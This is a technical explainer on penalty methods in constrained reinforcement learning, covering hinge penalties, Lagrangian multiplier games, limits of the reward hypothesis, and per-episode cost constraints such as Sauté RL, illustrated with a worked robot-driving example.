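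Papers differ in how explicitly they state this premise. Zhang and colleagues derive it from the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which characterize an optimum by the effect of small changes around it. Without convexity, those conditions do not rule out a distant policy with a higher Lagrangian. Milosevic and colleagues justify the step by convexity, and *Beyond Distribution Matching* lists the inequality itself among its assumptions.

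The failure occurs, for example, when the five crowded stretches come first and the robot's controller can only drive the first k stretches fast and the rest slowly. The robot earns 1 for each of the first five fast stretches and 3 for each one after that, so its frontier gets steeper as the cost rises. With d = 7, the best choice is k = 7, which earns 5 + 6 = 11. For this policy to maximize J_R − λ·J_C, it must score at least as well as driving everything fast, which requires 11 − 7λ ≥ 20 − 10λ, or λ ≥ 3. But scoring at least as well as driving everything slowly requires 11 − 7λ ≥ 0, or λ ≤ 11/7 (about 1.6), so no multiplier works.

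The hinge nevertheless works for this controller. Each fast stretch over the budget adds 3 to the reward, so any β above 3 makes k = 7 the unique best choice. The premise in step 3 is therefore sufficient for exactness but not necessary. Without it, though, the designer loses the guarantee about how large β must be. The earlier bound gave a λ* of at most 20/7 for a budget of 7, but at β = 2.9 driving every stretch fast scores 20 − 8.7 = 11.3, which beats the 11 from k = 7. The required β is also sensitive to small changes in the budget. With d = 7.9, an eighth fast stretch exceeds the budget by only 0.1 and still adds 3 to the reward, so β has to be above 30.

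Engineers often restrict themselves to policies that never randomize. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) points out that the usual argument from occupancy measures does not carry over to these policies, because their occupancy measures do not form a convex set. For continuous spaces, it recovers the equality between the constrained problem and its Lagrangian dual under a non-atomicity assumption, roughly that no single state ever has positive probability.

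Paternain and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting loss for neural networks. The bound is proportional to the network's approximation error, with a factor that grows with the multipliers and with how far into the future the discounting reaches. They illustrate this with an agent that must avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they force the agent to treat larger blocks of the map as a single state, the loss increases, and with very large blocks the agent fails to learn a successful policy. They also caution that common networks cannot represent every policy, because these networks output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance.

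Yang and colleagues replace convexity with a condition on slopes. Wherever a constraint is violated, the slope of the penalty term, before multiplication by β, must be at least some δ > 0. If the objective's slope is never steeper than L, any constant β slightly above L/δ makes an approximate stationary point of the penalized problem close to an approximate KKT point of the original. This guarantee is weaker than the theorem's for finite CMDPs, because a KKT point may not be the best policy, even among those the network can represent.

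### The squared hinge

The hinge has a kink at the budget, which complicates gradient methods. Squaring it removes the kink:

J_R(π) − β·max(0, J_C(π) − d)²

This objective is smooth, but it is generally not exact. For the robot with d = 7 and F between 7 and 10, it equals 17 + (F − 7) − β·(F − 7)², which peaks at F = 7 + 1/(2β). The excess over d halves when β doubles, but it stays above zero for every finite β. At β = 2, the peak is at F = 7.25, with a score of 17.125, compared with 17 for the correct policy. The peak moves to F = 7.025 at β = 20 and to F = 7.0025 at β = 200.

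The excess persists because the squared penalty is nearly flat close to the budget. The first small step over the limit adds almost no penalty but gains reward at the rate λ*. As Dolgopolik explains, a smooth penalty that is zero within the constraints and positive outside has zero slope at the constrained optimum, so it cannot keep the solution there if crossing the boundary would still improve the objective alone. The squared hinge causes no excess when the budget does not bind, as with d = 12, where the robot already drives everything fast.

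A method can keep the smooth penalty if something else supplies the slope that penalty lacks at the budget. *A unifying theory of exactness of linear penalty functions II* (2018) describes penalties with an additional parameter as the alternative to a kink. Belouadah and colleagues add a squared hinge to the Lagrangian and keep an adjustable multiplier λ, which makes the effective multiplier λ plus a term proportional to the current violation. That term is zero at the budget, where λ alone balances the reward, so the squared hinge does not shift the KKT solutions.

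Some methods use the squared hinge on its own. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) bases its main policy gradient method on it, but finds the plain hinge more favorable for the theory of non-smooth problems. Yang and colleagues chose the plain hinge partly because it works with a constant weight, whereas the squared hinge needs a large one.

### A multiplier that responds to the policy

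The hinge and the fixed weight are both built from the Lagrangian. For any number x,

β·max(0, x) = the maximum of λ·x over all λ from 0 to β

If x is positive, the maximum is at λ = β. If x is negative, it is at λ = 0, and if x is zero, every λ gives zero. Setting x = J_C(π) − d gives

H_β(π) = the minimum over λ from 0 to β of [ J_R(π) − λ·(J_C(π) − d) ]

The expression in brackets is the Lagrangian, so the hinge penalty is a Lagrangian whose multiplier depends on the policy and never exceeds β. For the robot with d = 7 and β = 2, the minimizing multiplier is 2 for a policy with an expected cost of 10 and 0 for one with an expected cost of 5. The constrained optimum has an expected cost of exactly 7, so its Lagrangian is 17 for every multiplier.

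Fixing λ at a number w turns the bracket into the per-step penalty plus the constant w·d. If λ is instead chosen to minimize the bracket for each policy, with no upper limit, a policy over the budget scores minus infinity, so maximizing over policies is the same as solving the constrained problem.

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a cap to rewrite constrained reinforcement learning as a problem with a bounded set of multipliers. It shows that the cap leaves the optimal value unchanged if the set contains the optimal multiplier. Preserving the solutions requires a slightly stronger condition. For the robot with d = 7 and β = 1, the optimal value is still 17, but policies over the budget also reach it. Belouadah and colleagues also restrict their multiplier to between 0 and λ_max in their analysis. Apart from their squared correction, maximizing over that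 range gives a hinge with weight λ_max.

H_β fixes the policy first and then chooses the multiplier that gives that policy its lowest score. One can also reverse the order by finding the highest score any policy can reach at each multiplier, then choosing the multiplier where that score is lowest. With d = 7, the robot's highest score is 20 at λ = 0, 17 at λ = 1 and 19 at λ = 2. The lowest value is 17, the same as the maximum of H_β at β = 2. The two orders give the same value whenever the policies include all mixtures, because the Lagrangian is linear in the occupancy measure and in λ.

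Equal values do not imply equal solutions, because policies that miss the budget can also be best responses to the optimal multiplier. For the controller that can only drive the first k stretches fast, even the values differ. The hinge with β above 3 gives 11, but the lowest best-response score is 14, at λ = 2, where driving every stretch slowly ties with driving every stretch fast.

### A game between policy and multiplier

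The two choices define a zero-sum game. One player picks a policy to raise J_R − λ·(J_C − d), and the other picks λ between 0 and β to lower it. For a given λ, the policy player faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward r − λ·c. Zahavy and colleagues use this kind of game to minimize any convex function of the occupancy measure, such as −H_β. In their general version, the second player sets a cost for every state and action, but for the hinge it only chooses λ.

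Their algorithm runs for K rounds. In each round, the second player chooses λ based on the earlier policies, and a standard learning algorithm then produces a policy for the resulting reward. The algorithm outputs the average of the K occupancy measures, which an even mixture of the K policies achieves.

For the robot with d = 7 and β = 2, suppose the second player changes λ by 0.1 times the excess cost J_C − 7 and keeps it between 0 and 2. Starting from λ = 0.95, five rounds go as follows:

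| λ | Best policy's F | J_R | J_C | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 1.25 |
| 1.25 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 1.05 |
| 1.05 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 0.85 |
| 0.85 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 1.15 |
| 1.15 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 0.95 |

After five rounds, λ is back at 0.95 and the cycle repeats. The policies never settle and none has a cost of 7, but over each cycle their average cost is (10 + 5 + 5 + 10 + 5)/5 = 7 and their average reward is (20 + 15 + 15 + 20 + 15)/5 = 17, which is the constrained optimum. A different starting value of λ only delays this cycle. From λ = 0.05, the robot drives everything fast for the first three rounds, and their effect on the average cost shrinks to about 0.09 after 103 rounds.

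The general guarantee uses regret, which is how much worse a player did on average than the best single choice in hindsight. Zahavy and colleagues show that the averaged policy falls short of the optimum by at most the sum of the two players' regrets. With suitable algorithms, both regrets shrink in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds halves the bound.

Zahavy and colleagues note that hard constraints make some ways of choosing the multiplier λ difficult to use, because the Lagrangian has no upper limit for some policies. The hinge removes this difficulty by capping λ at β, but the rule for choosing λ can still be a bad one. Zahavy and colleagues recommend "follow the leader" as typically the best choice in practice. This rule picks the λ that would have done best against all earlier policies together. For the hinge, that λ is β when the average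 cost so far is over the budget and 0 when it is under.

With d = 7 and β = 4, the robot drives everything slowly when λ = 4 and everything fast when λ = 0. The average cost approaches 7, but the resulting mixture of 30% slow policy and 70% fast policy earns 14 instead of 17. The regret guarantee for this rule depends on assumptions that a kinked objective like the hinge can violate. For constrained problems, the paper's table pairs the learner with online mirror descent, a family of gradual updates that includes the one in the robot's table.

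The policy player does not have to solve each round's problem completely. Zahavy and colleagues analyze learners that make a single update per round while the reward keeps changing. Their bound for getting within ε of the optimum grows as 1/ε² for such a learner, compared with 1/ε³ for one that nearly solves every round. Both bounds assume that the second player knows the occupancy measure of each policy, but in practice it has to estimate this from sampled episodes.

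Averaging also requires storing many policies or training one that reproduces their mixture. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) instead presents updates that make the latest policy converge to a solution.

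## Why no reward function reproduces the hinge

In the game between policy and multiplier, the agent trains on the reward r − λ·c, and λ changes from round to round. A designer might hope to replace this series of rewards with one cleverer reward, perhaps one that varies over time or depends on everything the agent has done so far in the episode. No such reward reproduces the hinge, for the following reason:

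1. The expected sum of any reward is linear over mixtures of policies.
2. The hinge penalty is not linear over mixtures if some policies cost less than the budget and others cost more.
3. Therefore no reward has an expected sum that equals the hinge penalty for every policy.

### Any reward is linear over mixtures

A reward function is a rule that the designer fixes before training and that assigns a number to each step of an episode. The rule may use the current state and action, the step number or the whole history of the episode. Let h stand for the complete record of an episode and G(h) for the sum of its rewards, with discounting if there is any. The expected sum for a policy π is

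V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π) · G(h)

where P(h | π) is the probability that π produces the episode h. If there are infinitely many possible episodes, an integral replaces the sum.

Now let a mixture draw π₁ with probability α and π₂ otherwise. It produces the episode h with probability α·P(h | π₁) + (1 − α)·P(h | π₂), so

V(mixture) = α·V(π₁) + (1 − α)·V(π₂)

The argument holds however complicated G is, because a given episode has the same total whichever policy produced it. It fails only if G itself changes with the policy. Some algorithms use such pseudo-rewards and recompute them whenever the policy changes.

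### The exact condition

Because J_R is linear over mixtures of policies, the objective H_β = J_R − β·max(0, J_C − d) is linear only if its hinge term is. For β > 0, there is a reward whose expected sum equals the hinge term for every policy if and only if either no policy has J_C above d or no policy has J_C below d.

If no policy has an expected cumulative cost J_C above d, the hinge term is always zero, and a reward of zero at every step reproduces it. If no policy has an expected cumulative cost below d, the hinge term equals β·(J_C − d) for every policy. A reward of β·c per step, with the constant β·d subtracted once at the start, reproduces this. This second case occurs, for example, when the budget d is zero and costs are never negative.

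In the remaining case, some policy π₁ has a cost a below d and some policy π₂ has a cost b above d. Mix them so that the average cost is exactly d, which means drawing π₂ with probability

p = (d − a) / (b − a)

The mixture is on budget, so its hinge term is zero. The hinge term of π₁ is also zero, and that of π₂ is β·(b − d). A quantity that is linear over mixtures would therefore give the mixture

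p·β·(b − d) = β·(d − a)·(b − d) / (b − a)

This number is positive, so the hinge term is not linear and no reward reproduces it.

The formula also gives the size of the error. For the robot with d = 7 and β = 2, the error is 2·2·3/5 = 2.4 when the two policies are driving fast only on open stretches (a = 5) and driving fast everywhere (b = 10). Any per-step charge that matches the hinge penalty for these two policies assigns 2.4 to the mixture of them that exactly meets the budget, where the hinge penalty is zero.

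Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, make the same point about a wider class of objectives, which includes penalized safety constraints. They write that concave functions of the occupancy measure are in general nonlinear, and hence not the expected sum of any fixed rewards. The qualifier "in general" is needed because a function with a kink can still be linear over every policy that exists. With a budget of 12, for example, the robot's expected cost never reaches the kink.

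### A mixture that scores higher than both of its parts

A designer who only needs to compare policies could use a reward that ranks them all in the same order as the hinge, even if the values differ. Such a reward sometimes exists. Suppose the road had only the five crowded stretches, so that J_R and J_C both equal F, the expected number of fast stretches. With d = 3 and β = 0.5, the hinge score rises steadily from 0 at F = 0 to 4 at F = 5. The reward r alone ranks the policies identically, although it gives the policy with F = 5 a score of 5 instead of 4. But this hinge is too weak to enforce its budget, because the score keeps rising after F exceeds 3.

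On the full road, with d = 7 and β = 2, three policies are enough to rule out a matching reward:

| Policy | J_R | J_C | Hinge penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast on open stretches only | 15 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| Fast everywhere | 20 | 10 | 6 | 14 |
| Even mixture of the two | 17.5 | 7.5 | 1 | 16.5 |

For any reward function, the mixture's expected total reward is halfway between those of its two policies. With the hinge penalty, the mixture scores higher than both, because one policy leaves 2 units of the budget unused and the other exceeds it by 3, so the mixture exceeds the budget by only 0.5 on average.

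The same failure occurs whenever β exceeds λ*, some policy is strictly under the budget, and some policy π₂ over the budget earns more reward than the constrained optimum π*. Let π₁ be a mixture of π* with a tiny share of the policy under the budget, so that π₁ is strictly under the budget and scores almost as well as π*. As probability shifts from π₁ to π₂, the mixture is at first under the budget, so its score equals its reward, which rises. For any per-step reward with the same ranking, expected total reward would have to rise too. Because it is linear in the mixing probability, it would keep rising all the way to π₂, which would then rank above π₁. But because β exceeds λ*, π₂ scores strictly less than π*, and so also less than π₁ if the share is small enough.

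The argument also holds for a policy that picks each action afresh, as a neural network normally does, instead of drawing a whole policy at the start. For a reward on states and actions, the difference doesn't matter, since a memoryless policy can have the same occupancy measure as the mixture. A history-based reward could distinguish between the two, because they may produce different sets of episodes, but randomizing a single decision rules out this kind of reward too. Suppose the robot drives the open stretches and one crowded stretch fast, a second crowded stretch fast with probability ½, a third with probability q, and the last two slowly. Then J_C = 6.5 + q and J_R = 16.5 + q. The hinge score is 16.5 at q = 0, 17 at q = ½ and 16.5 at q = 1. The robot passes the third crowded stretch once, so the expected sum of any reward is linear in q. If that sum is equal at q = 0 and q = 1, it must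 have the same value at q = ½, where the hinge score is higher.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study objectives that combine several expected sums, such as J_R and J_C. They prove that if any Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the current step, gives the same ranking as such an objective, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. It is therefore enough to check weighted sums of r and c. Under the budget, the hinge score ignores cost, so the weight on c would have to be zero. Over the budget, each unit of cost offsets β units of reward, so the weight on c would have to be −β times the weight on r. No single pair of weights meets both conditions when reward and cost can vary independently, as they can for the robot.

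Their proof relies on a lemma that the set of occupancy measures is open, but the set is a polytope that includes its faces and corners, so it is not open. The theorem still holds because the proof needs only one interior point.

Skalse and Abate also apply the theorem to a stricter version of the constrained problem, which ranks every policy that meets the constraint above every policy that doesn't. It ranks those that meet the constraint by reward and the rest by how close they come to meeting it. No Markov reward gives this ranking unless the threshold lies at or beyond an end of the attainable range, or the two rewards already rank all policies identically. The same threshold exception applies to the hinge's values.

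*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) discusses history-based rewards and compares 17 ways of specifying an objective by the rankings they can produce. Two of these apply a nonlinear function to a sum of rewards. One applies the function to each episode's total and then averages the results. If the function can be arbitrary, this method can produce every ranking that a score for whole episodes can. The other averages the totals before applying the function, and can produce rankings that no score for whole episodes can.

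Their example is an objective that equals 1 if a certain episode has a probability of at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. With a score that favors this episode, raising its probability above 0.5 still improves the expected score, but the objective stays at 1. The hinge also applies its nonlinear function after averaging, and improvements beyond its threshold don't change its value. Subramani and colleagues define their rankings over memoryless policies, but they note that such negative results also hold when policies can use the past.

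### Copying only the best policy

The reward and the hinge are equivalent in the weakest sense if they have the same best policies. How far a reward can meet this standard depends on the budget.

With a budget of 5, the reward r − 2c succeeds completely, because it has the same single best policy as the hinge.

With a budget of 7, a designer who already knows the optimal policy can write a reward that produces it. For example, the robot could receive 1 for driving fast on each open stretch and on the first two crowded ones, −1 for driving fast on the other three, and 0 for driving slowly. The only policy that maximizes this reward has a cost of 7 and an original reward of 17, which is optimal. Skalse and Abate note that for any deterministic memoryless policy, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal, and they call the problem "rather trivial" if that is all the reward has to do.

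This reward ranks other policies badly. Driving fast on the open stretches and the last two crowded ones also scores 17 under the hinge, but the reward gives it only 5 − 2 = 3. Driving fast on the open stretches alone scores only 15 under the hinge but receives 5. An algorithm that stops short of the optimum could therefore settle on the worse of these two. Skalse and Abate prefer to compare rankings because training in complex environments seldom finds the best policy. The designer would also have to solve the problem again and rewrite the reward whenever the budget or the road changed.

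Even if we already know which policies are optimal under the hinge at d = 7, we cannot find a Markov reward with exactly the same set of optimal policies. Skalse and Abate show that for any such reward, each state has a list of allowed actions, and a policy is optimal if it keeps to those lists. Under the hinge, some optimal policies drive a given crowded stretch fast and others drive it slowly. The lists would therefore have to allow both speeds on all five crowded stretches, which would make driving fast on all of them optimal too, and under the hinge it is not.

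With a budget of 7.5, no reward can even make one of the hinge's optimal policies its only optimal policy. Every optimal policy under the hinge randomizes, but every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, which is therefore not optimal under the hinge. This also holds for rewards that depend on history, because a randomized policy on this road is a mixture of deterministic ones, and a mixture cannot have a higher expected total reward than the best policy in it.

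Zahavy and colleagues state a more general result in their Lemma 1. For some decision process and some convex function f of the occupancy measure, no stationary reward (one that does not change over time) has the same set of optima as f. They give the same reason. Their example of f is negative entropy, which is lowest when the agent spreads its visits as evenly as possible. The negative of the hinge score is also convex, so the robot with a budget of 7.5 is another example. The title of their paper says that reward is enough for such problems, but this refers to a sequence of changing rewards, as in the game between policy and multiplier.

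For β = 2, the three kinds of equivalence compare as follows:

| Budget d | Same values | Same ranking | Same best policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | no | no | yes, with r − 2c |
| 7 | no | no | only one of many |
| 7.5 | no | no | no |
| 12 | yes | yes | yes, with r alone |

The need to randomize may be slight in practice. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites Altman's book for the result that a finite problem with n constraints always has an optimal policy that randomizes in at most n states. With a budget of 7.5, the robot has to randomize on only one crowded stretch, and doing so raises its reward by just 0.5.

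The relative gain is much larger in a two-state example from the same post, rewritten here with a cost. The agent starts on the left with probability ¾ and on the right otherwise, and only the first step counts. On the left, moving has a reward and a cost of 1, and staying has neither. An agent that starts on the right gets a reward of 1 and a cost of −1 whatever it does. The budget is 0. Always moving has an expected cost of ¾ − ¼ = ½, which exceeds the budget, and always staying has an expected reward of only ¼. Moving with probability ⅓ has an expected cost of exactly 0 and an expected reward of ½, twice that of the best deterministic policy within the budget.

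### The reward hypothesis

These results bear on the reward hypothesis in reinforcement learning, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. The hypothesis is that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal. A goal that includes a budget on average cost is an obvious test case.

Szepesvári gives a theorem, which he also credits to Altman, that constrained problems cannot in general be turned into ordinary decision processes with the same states and actions. He concludes that the reward hypothesis "appears to be limiting" for problems with such constraints. The theorem leaves open whether a larger state would help. Adding the running cost to the state lets a Markov reward depend on the cost so far, but such a reward still gives each episode a fixed total. The expected total is therefore linear over mixtures of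 policies and cannot reproduce the hinge.

Memory does help with some other goals that Markov rewards cannot express. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) considers three ways of stating a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each, it finds tasks that no Markov reward captures, and provides algorithms that construct the reward when one exists. One of its counterexamples, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) analyzes, has two states and two actions, and the agent should take a different action in each state. The right action in one state therefore depends on what the agent does in the other. If the state is expanded to record the earlier choice, a Markov reward can express the task.

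Bowling and colleagues explain the difference between the two kinds of failure with five axioms on preferences over probability distributions of histories:

- *Completeness*: any two distributions are comparable, though they may tie.
- *Transitivity*: preferences do not go in circles.
- *Independence*: A is at least as good as B exactly when a mixture of A and C is at least as good as the same mixture of B and C.
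- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C ties with B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by that step's discount factor.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the first four axioms hold exactly when there is a utility for each history such that better distributions have higher expected utility. Setting the reward at each step to the resulting increase in utility gives a history-based reward. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward is possible exactly when the fifth axiom also holds, provided that the discount factor may differ between steps.

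The goal of taking different actions in two states violates only the fifth axiom, which is why adding memory can make it expressible as a reward. The hinge violates independence. With d = 7 and β = 2, let A be the policy that drives fast only on open stretches and B the one that drives fast everywhere. Under the hinge, A scores 15 and B scores 14, so A is preferred. Mixing each policy evenly with A reverses the preference, because A mixed with itself still scores 15, while B mixed with A scores 16.5.

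The paper has its own example of a constrained problem that violates independence. An agent moves left or right twice. In terms of cost, with a budget of 0, the four possible histories are:

| History | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 1 | 1 |
| Left, right | 0 | 1 |
| Right, left | 1 | 1 |
| Right, right | 0 | −1 |

Let A be an even mixture of right-left and right-right, with a reward of ½ and a cost of 0. Let B be left-left, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. A is preferable because B is over the budget. But if each is mixed evenly with right-right, both are within the budget, and B's mixture is preferable because its reward is ½ while A's is ¼. A hinge with any β above ½ gives the same reversal.

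Bowling and colleagues add that constrained problems can also violate continuity. Their example mistakenly treats right-right as over budget, which the table contradicts, but replacing it with left-right fixes the example. A's cost is exactly 0, so mixing in even a small share of left-right exceeds the budget and makes the result worse than every within-budget policy. No such mixture can therefore tie with a within-budget policy of intermediate reward.

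The hinge avoids this second problem because a small excess brings only a small penalty, so the score changes gradually along a mixture and passes through every value in between. The hinge therefore violates only independence among the first four axioms. This agrees with a remark by Subramani and colleagues that, when only finitely many episodes are possible, a ranking that no score for episodes can produce must violate continuity or independence.

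### Whether the hinge is a reasonable goal

A defender of the reward hypothesis can accept all of this and reply that a goal which violates independence is not coherent. Bowling and colleagues set out the conditions goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or rejecting it, and find that constrained problems do not always meet them. They argue for independence with the example of someone who prefers an apple to a banana. That person should also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate, because the chocolate is the same in both flips and should not affect the choice.

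The reply is persuasive if the robot will drive only once, because if it drives fast everywhere, it is little comfort that it might have driven more slowly. With a budget of 7 and β = 2, the best mixture of the fast-everywhere and open-only policies scores 17, the same as a policy that always drives fast on the open stretches and two crowded ones. Suppose the designer chooses the mixture and then sees the result of the draw. The robot is now committed to a policy that scores either 14 or 15, and either way the designer would rather switch to the one that scores 17. The designer's preference has changed even though they have learned nothing about the road.

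The argument is much less persuasive when many drives share a budget. Suppose the cost is fuel and a company has 7,000 units for 1,000 drives. When one robot draws the fast policy, drives that use less than their share still offset the extra fuel, so the company has no reason to change its mind. The average cost here stands in for the total fuel the company will use.

The defender can answer that the company's goal does satisfy the axioms if the history covers all the drives together. The company could score the whole set by its total reward, minus 2 for each unit of fuel over the shared budget. This is an ordinary utility for one long history, and some history-based reward expresses it. For two drives that each use the even mixture from the table, the shared budget is 14, and there are three possible results:

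| Drives that go fast everywhere | Probability | Score per drive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ¼ | 15 |
| 1 | ½ | 16.5 |
| 2 | ¼ | 14 |

The expected score is 15.5 per drive. As the number of drives grows, the average cost settles near 7.5 and the expected score approaches 16.5, the hinge score of the mixture.

So the reward hypothesis can accommodate a shared budget, but only with a reward that depends on the combined cost of all the drives. Safe reinforcement learning usually treats each drive as a separate episode. A reward for one episode cannot depend on how much of the budget the other episodes leave unused, so no per-episode reward reproduces the hinge.

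## Penalties on the cost of a single step or a single episode

A reward for one episode cannot express the hinge on expected cost, but it can express other hinges. A designer can apply the hinge to the cost of each step, or to the total cost of each episode, and average afterwards. Let C be the total cost of an episode with T steps and no discounting, so that J_C = E[C]. The three penalties are

- on expected cost: β·max(0, E[C] − d)
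- on each episode's cost: β·E[ max(0, C − d) ]
- on each step's cost: β·E[ Σₜ max(0, cₜ − d/T) ]

For any policy, each penalty in this list is at least as large as the one above it. A hinge on each episode prevents low-cost episodes from offsetting high-cost ones, and a hinge on each step also prevents low-cost steps from offsetting high-cost ones.

### A hinge on each step

A larger penalty does not necessarily keep the robot within its budget. With d = 7, each of the ten stretches gets an equal share of 0.7. A fast stretch has a cost of 1, which is 0.3 above its share, so with β = 2 the penalty is 0.6 for each fast stretch and zero for each slow one. Driving fast earns at least 1 on every stretch, so the robot drives all ten fast and exceeds its budget by 3.

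At F = 10, the total charge is 6, the same as under the hinge on expected cost. But at F = 7, the charge is 4.2 under the step hinge and zero under the hinge on expected cost. Under the step hinge, going from seven fast stretches to ten adds 3 to the reward and only 1.8 to the charge.

Raising β does not help. Every fast stretch has the same cost, so the step hinge is a per-step penalty with weight 0.3β, and no such weight selects F = 7 alone.

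When costs vary in size, the step hinge can penalize two episodes differently even if their total costs are equal, which the plain per-step penalty cannot do. With β = 2, an episode with ten costs of 0.7 receives no penalty, while an episode with one cost of 7 and nine of zero receives a penalty of 12.6, although both total 7. The step hinge therefore suits quantities that are dangerous at a particular moment, such as force or temperature. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) associates limits on every step with extremely safety-critical uses, and gives planetary exploration and healthcare as examples.

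In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty*, Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020) train a bioreactor controller with a squared hinge penalty on each step's violation. They want a chosen probability that the process stays within its limits at every step of a run, so they tighten the limits by safety margins and adjust the margins by bisection until enough simulated runs comply. They warn that a large penalty weight tends to make the policy too cautious and a small one lets it ignore the limits.

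### Adding the running cost to the state

For a hinge on each episode's cost, the charge for a step depends on how much the episode has already cost. Let kₜ be the cost accumulated before step t. If the state includes kₜ, the designer can use the reward

rₜ − β·[ max(0, kₜ + cₜ − d) − max(0, kₜ − d) ]

The bracketed term is how much this step increases the excess over the budget. Over an episode these increases add up to max(0, C − d), so the expected sum of the rewards is J_R − β·E[max(0, C − d)]. With d = 7 and β = 2, the robot receives no penalty for its first seven fast stretches and a penalty of 2 for each one after that.

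Jiang, Mai and colleagues analyze this reward in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023). If the task discounts later rewards, they divide each charge by γᵗ, which cancels the discount and leaves the charges as a plain sum. They prove that an optimal policy for this reward also earns the most task reward subject to some limit on the average excess, E[max(0, C − d)]. This is Everett's theorem with the average excess in place of the cost, so the limit is that policy's own average excess.

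Jiang and colleagues call this a limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR), but CVaR usually means the average cost over a worst fraction of episodes, such as the costliest 5%. The average excess is taken over all episodes and measured above a fixed threshold.

If every episode over the budget receives the same penalty, however large its excess, the reward encodes a limit on the fraction of such episodes. If the penalty weight is infinite, the reward encodes a limit on the cost of every episode. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes this constraint as P(C ≤ d) = 1 and calls it an almost surely cumulative constraint, where "almost surely" means with probability 1.

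The algorithms that Jiang and colleagues test use a harsher penalty, which applies to the whole cost of any episode that exceeds the budget. For the robot with d = 7 and a weight of 2, the eighth fast stretch would then add a penalty of 16. They prove that a large enough weight on this penalty keeps the expected cost within budget, but their formula for the weight divides by zero, and so gives an infinite weight, whenever some policy uses exactly the whole budget in every episode. This happens for the robot with d = 7, even though any weight above 0.3 would be enough.

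They tested two such algorithms on a grid with pits, where the expected cost must stay below 2 and falling into a pit costs between 1 and 1.5. Both met the limit after about 1,000 episodes. One competing method earned more reward but exceeded the limit by more than twice its value, and another never met it. The experiment shows that a penalty on single episodes can satisfy a limit on expected cost. It doesn't show how much reward is lost by using the stricter penalty, because the comparison did not include the best policy for the expected-cost limit. They also acknowledge that the penalty weight may need tuning for each environment.

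### Sauté RL

In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) aim to enforce a cost limit on every episode. They add the remaining budget to the state, where it starts at d and falls with each cost. In their notation, the agent minimizes a task cost, and a large number n replaces this cost at every step once the remaining budget is negative. An infinite n would enforce the limit exactly. They prove that the optimal values for finite n converge to those for infinite n, and that the optimal action depends only on the original state and the remaining budget.

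The total penalty depends on n and on how long the episode continues after the budget runs out, but not on how far the cost exceeds the budget. An episode that exceeds the budget near its end is therefore penalized less than one that does so early. In theory, a very large n makes this difference unimportant, but it causes problems in training. On a double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high safety costs, but there were more of them at 10,000 and 100,000. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, since the ordinary task costs lie between 0 and 1.

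The method changes only the environment, so it works with existing learning algorithms. The researchers tested it with three of them on the task of swinging a pendulum upright, training five policies per algorithm and running each policy 100 times. All runs stayed within the budget. Lagrangian versions of the same algorithms sometimes exceeded it, as did Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which builds an average-cost constraint into each policy update. Each algorithm's 500 runs without a violation are still compatible with a violation rate of about 0.6%, so the result is better evidence that violations are rare than that they never occur. In a more complex navigation task, a few runs of the new method did exceed the budget.

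On the double pendulum, the Lagrangian method and CPO met the limit on average by favoring the task from some starting positions and safety from others. A constraint on J_C allows this, so it is not a failure of those methods. When Sootla and colleagues removed the remaining budget from the state, their method left much of the budget unused and did worse at the task. On the simpler pendulum, removing it made little difference, because all runs started from nearly the same position and had used similar amounts of budget at any given time.

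Because the budget is part of the state, one policy can also serve several budgets. Sootla and colleagues found that policies trained on budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 stayed within budgets of 40 and 80 more reliably than policies trained only on a budget of 60. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) adapts the construction to text generation. The method tracks the remaining budget while a language model writes and uses a separately trained critic to guide the output without retraining the model.

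### Policies with the same averages

The difference between a hinge on expected cost and one on each episode is easiest to see in policies with the same expected reward and cost. All three policies below drive the open stretches fast. One tosses a coin at the start to choose between driving all the crowded stretches slowly (F = 5) and driving them all fast (F = 10). Another tosses a separate coin on each crowded stretch. The last drives two crowded stretches fast, tosses a coin on a third and drives the remaining two slowly. With d = 7 and β = 2:

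| Policy | J_R | J_C | Average excess | Score, hinge on expected cost | Score, hinge on each episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coin at the start | 17.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| A coin on each crowded stretch | 17.5 | 7.5 | 0.72 | 16.5 | 16.06 |
| A coin on one crowded stretch | 17.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 |

Flipping a coin on each crowded stretch gives 3, 4 or 5 heads with probabilities 10/32, 5/32 and 1/32, for an excess of 1, 2 or 3. The average excess is (10 + 10 + 3)/32 = 23/32, or about 0.72, and the score is 17.5 − 2 × 23/32 ≈ 16.06.

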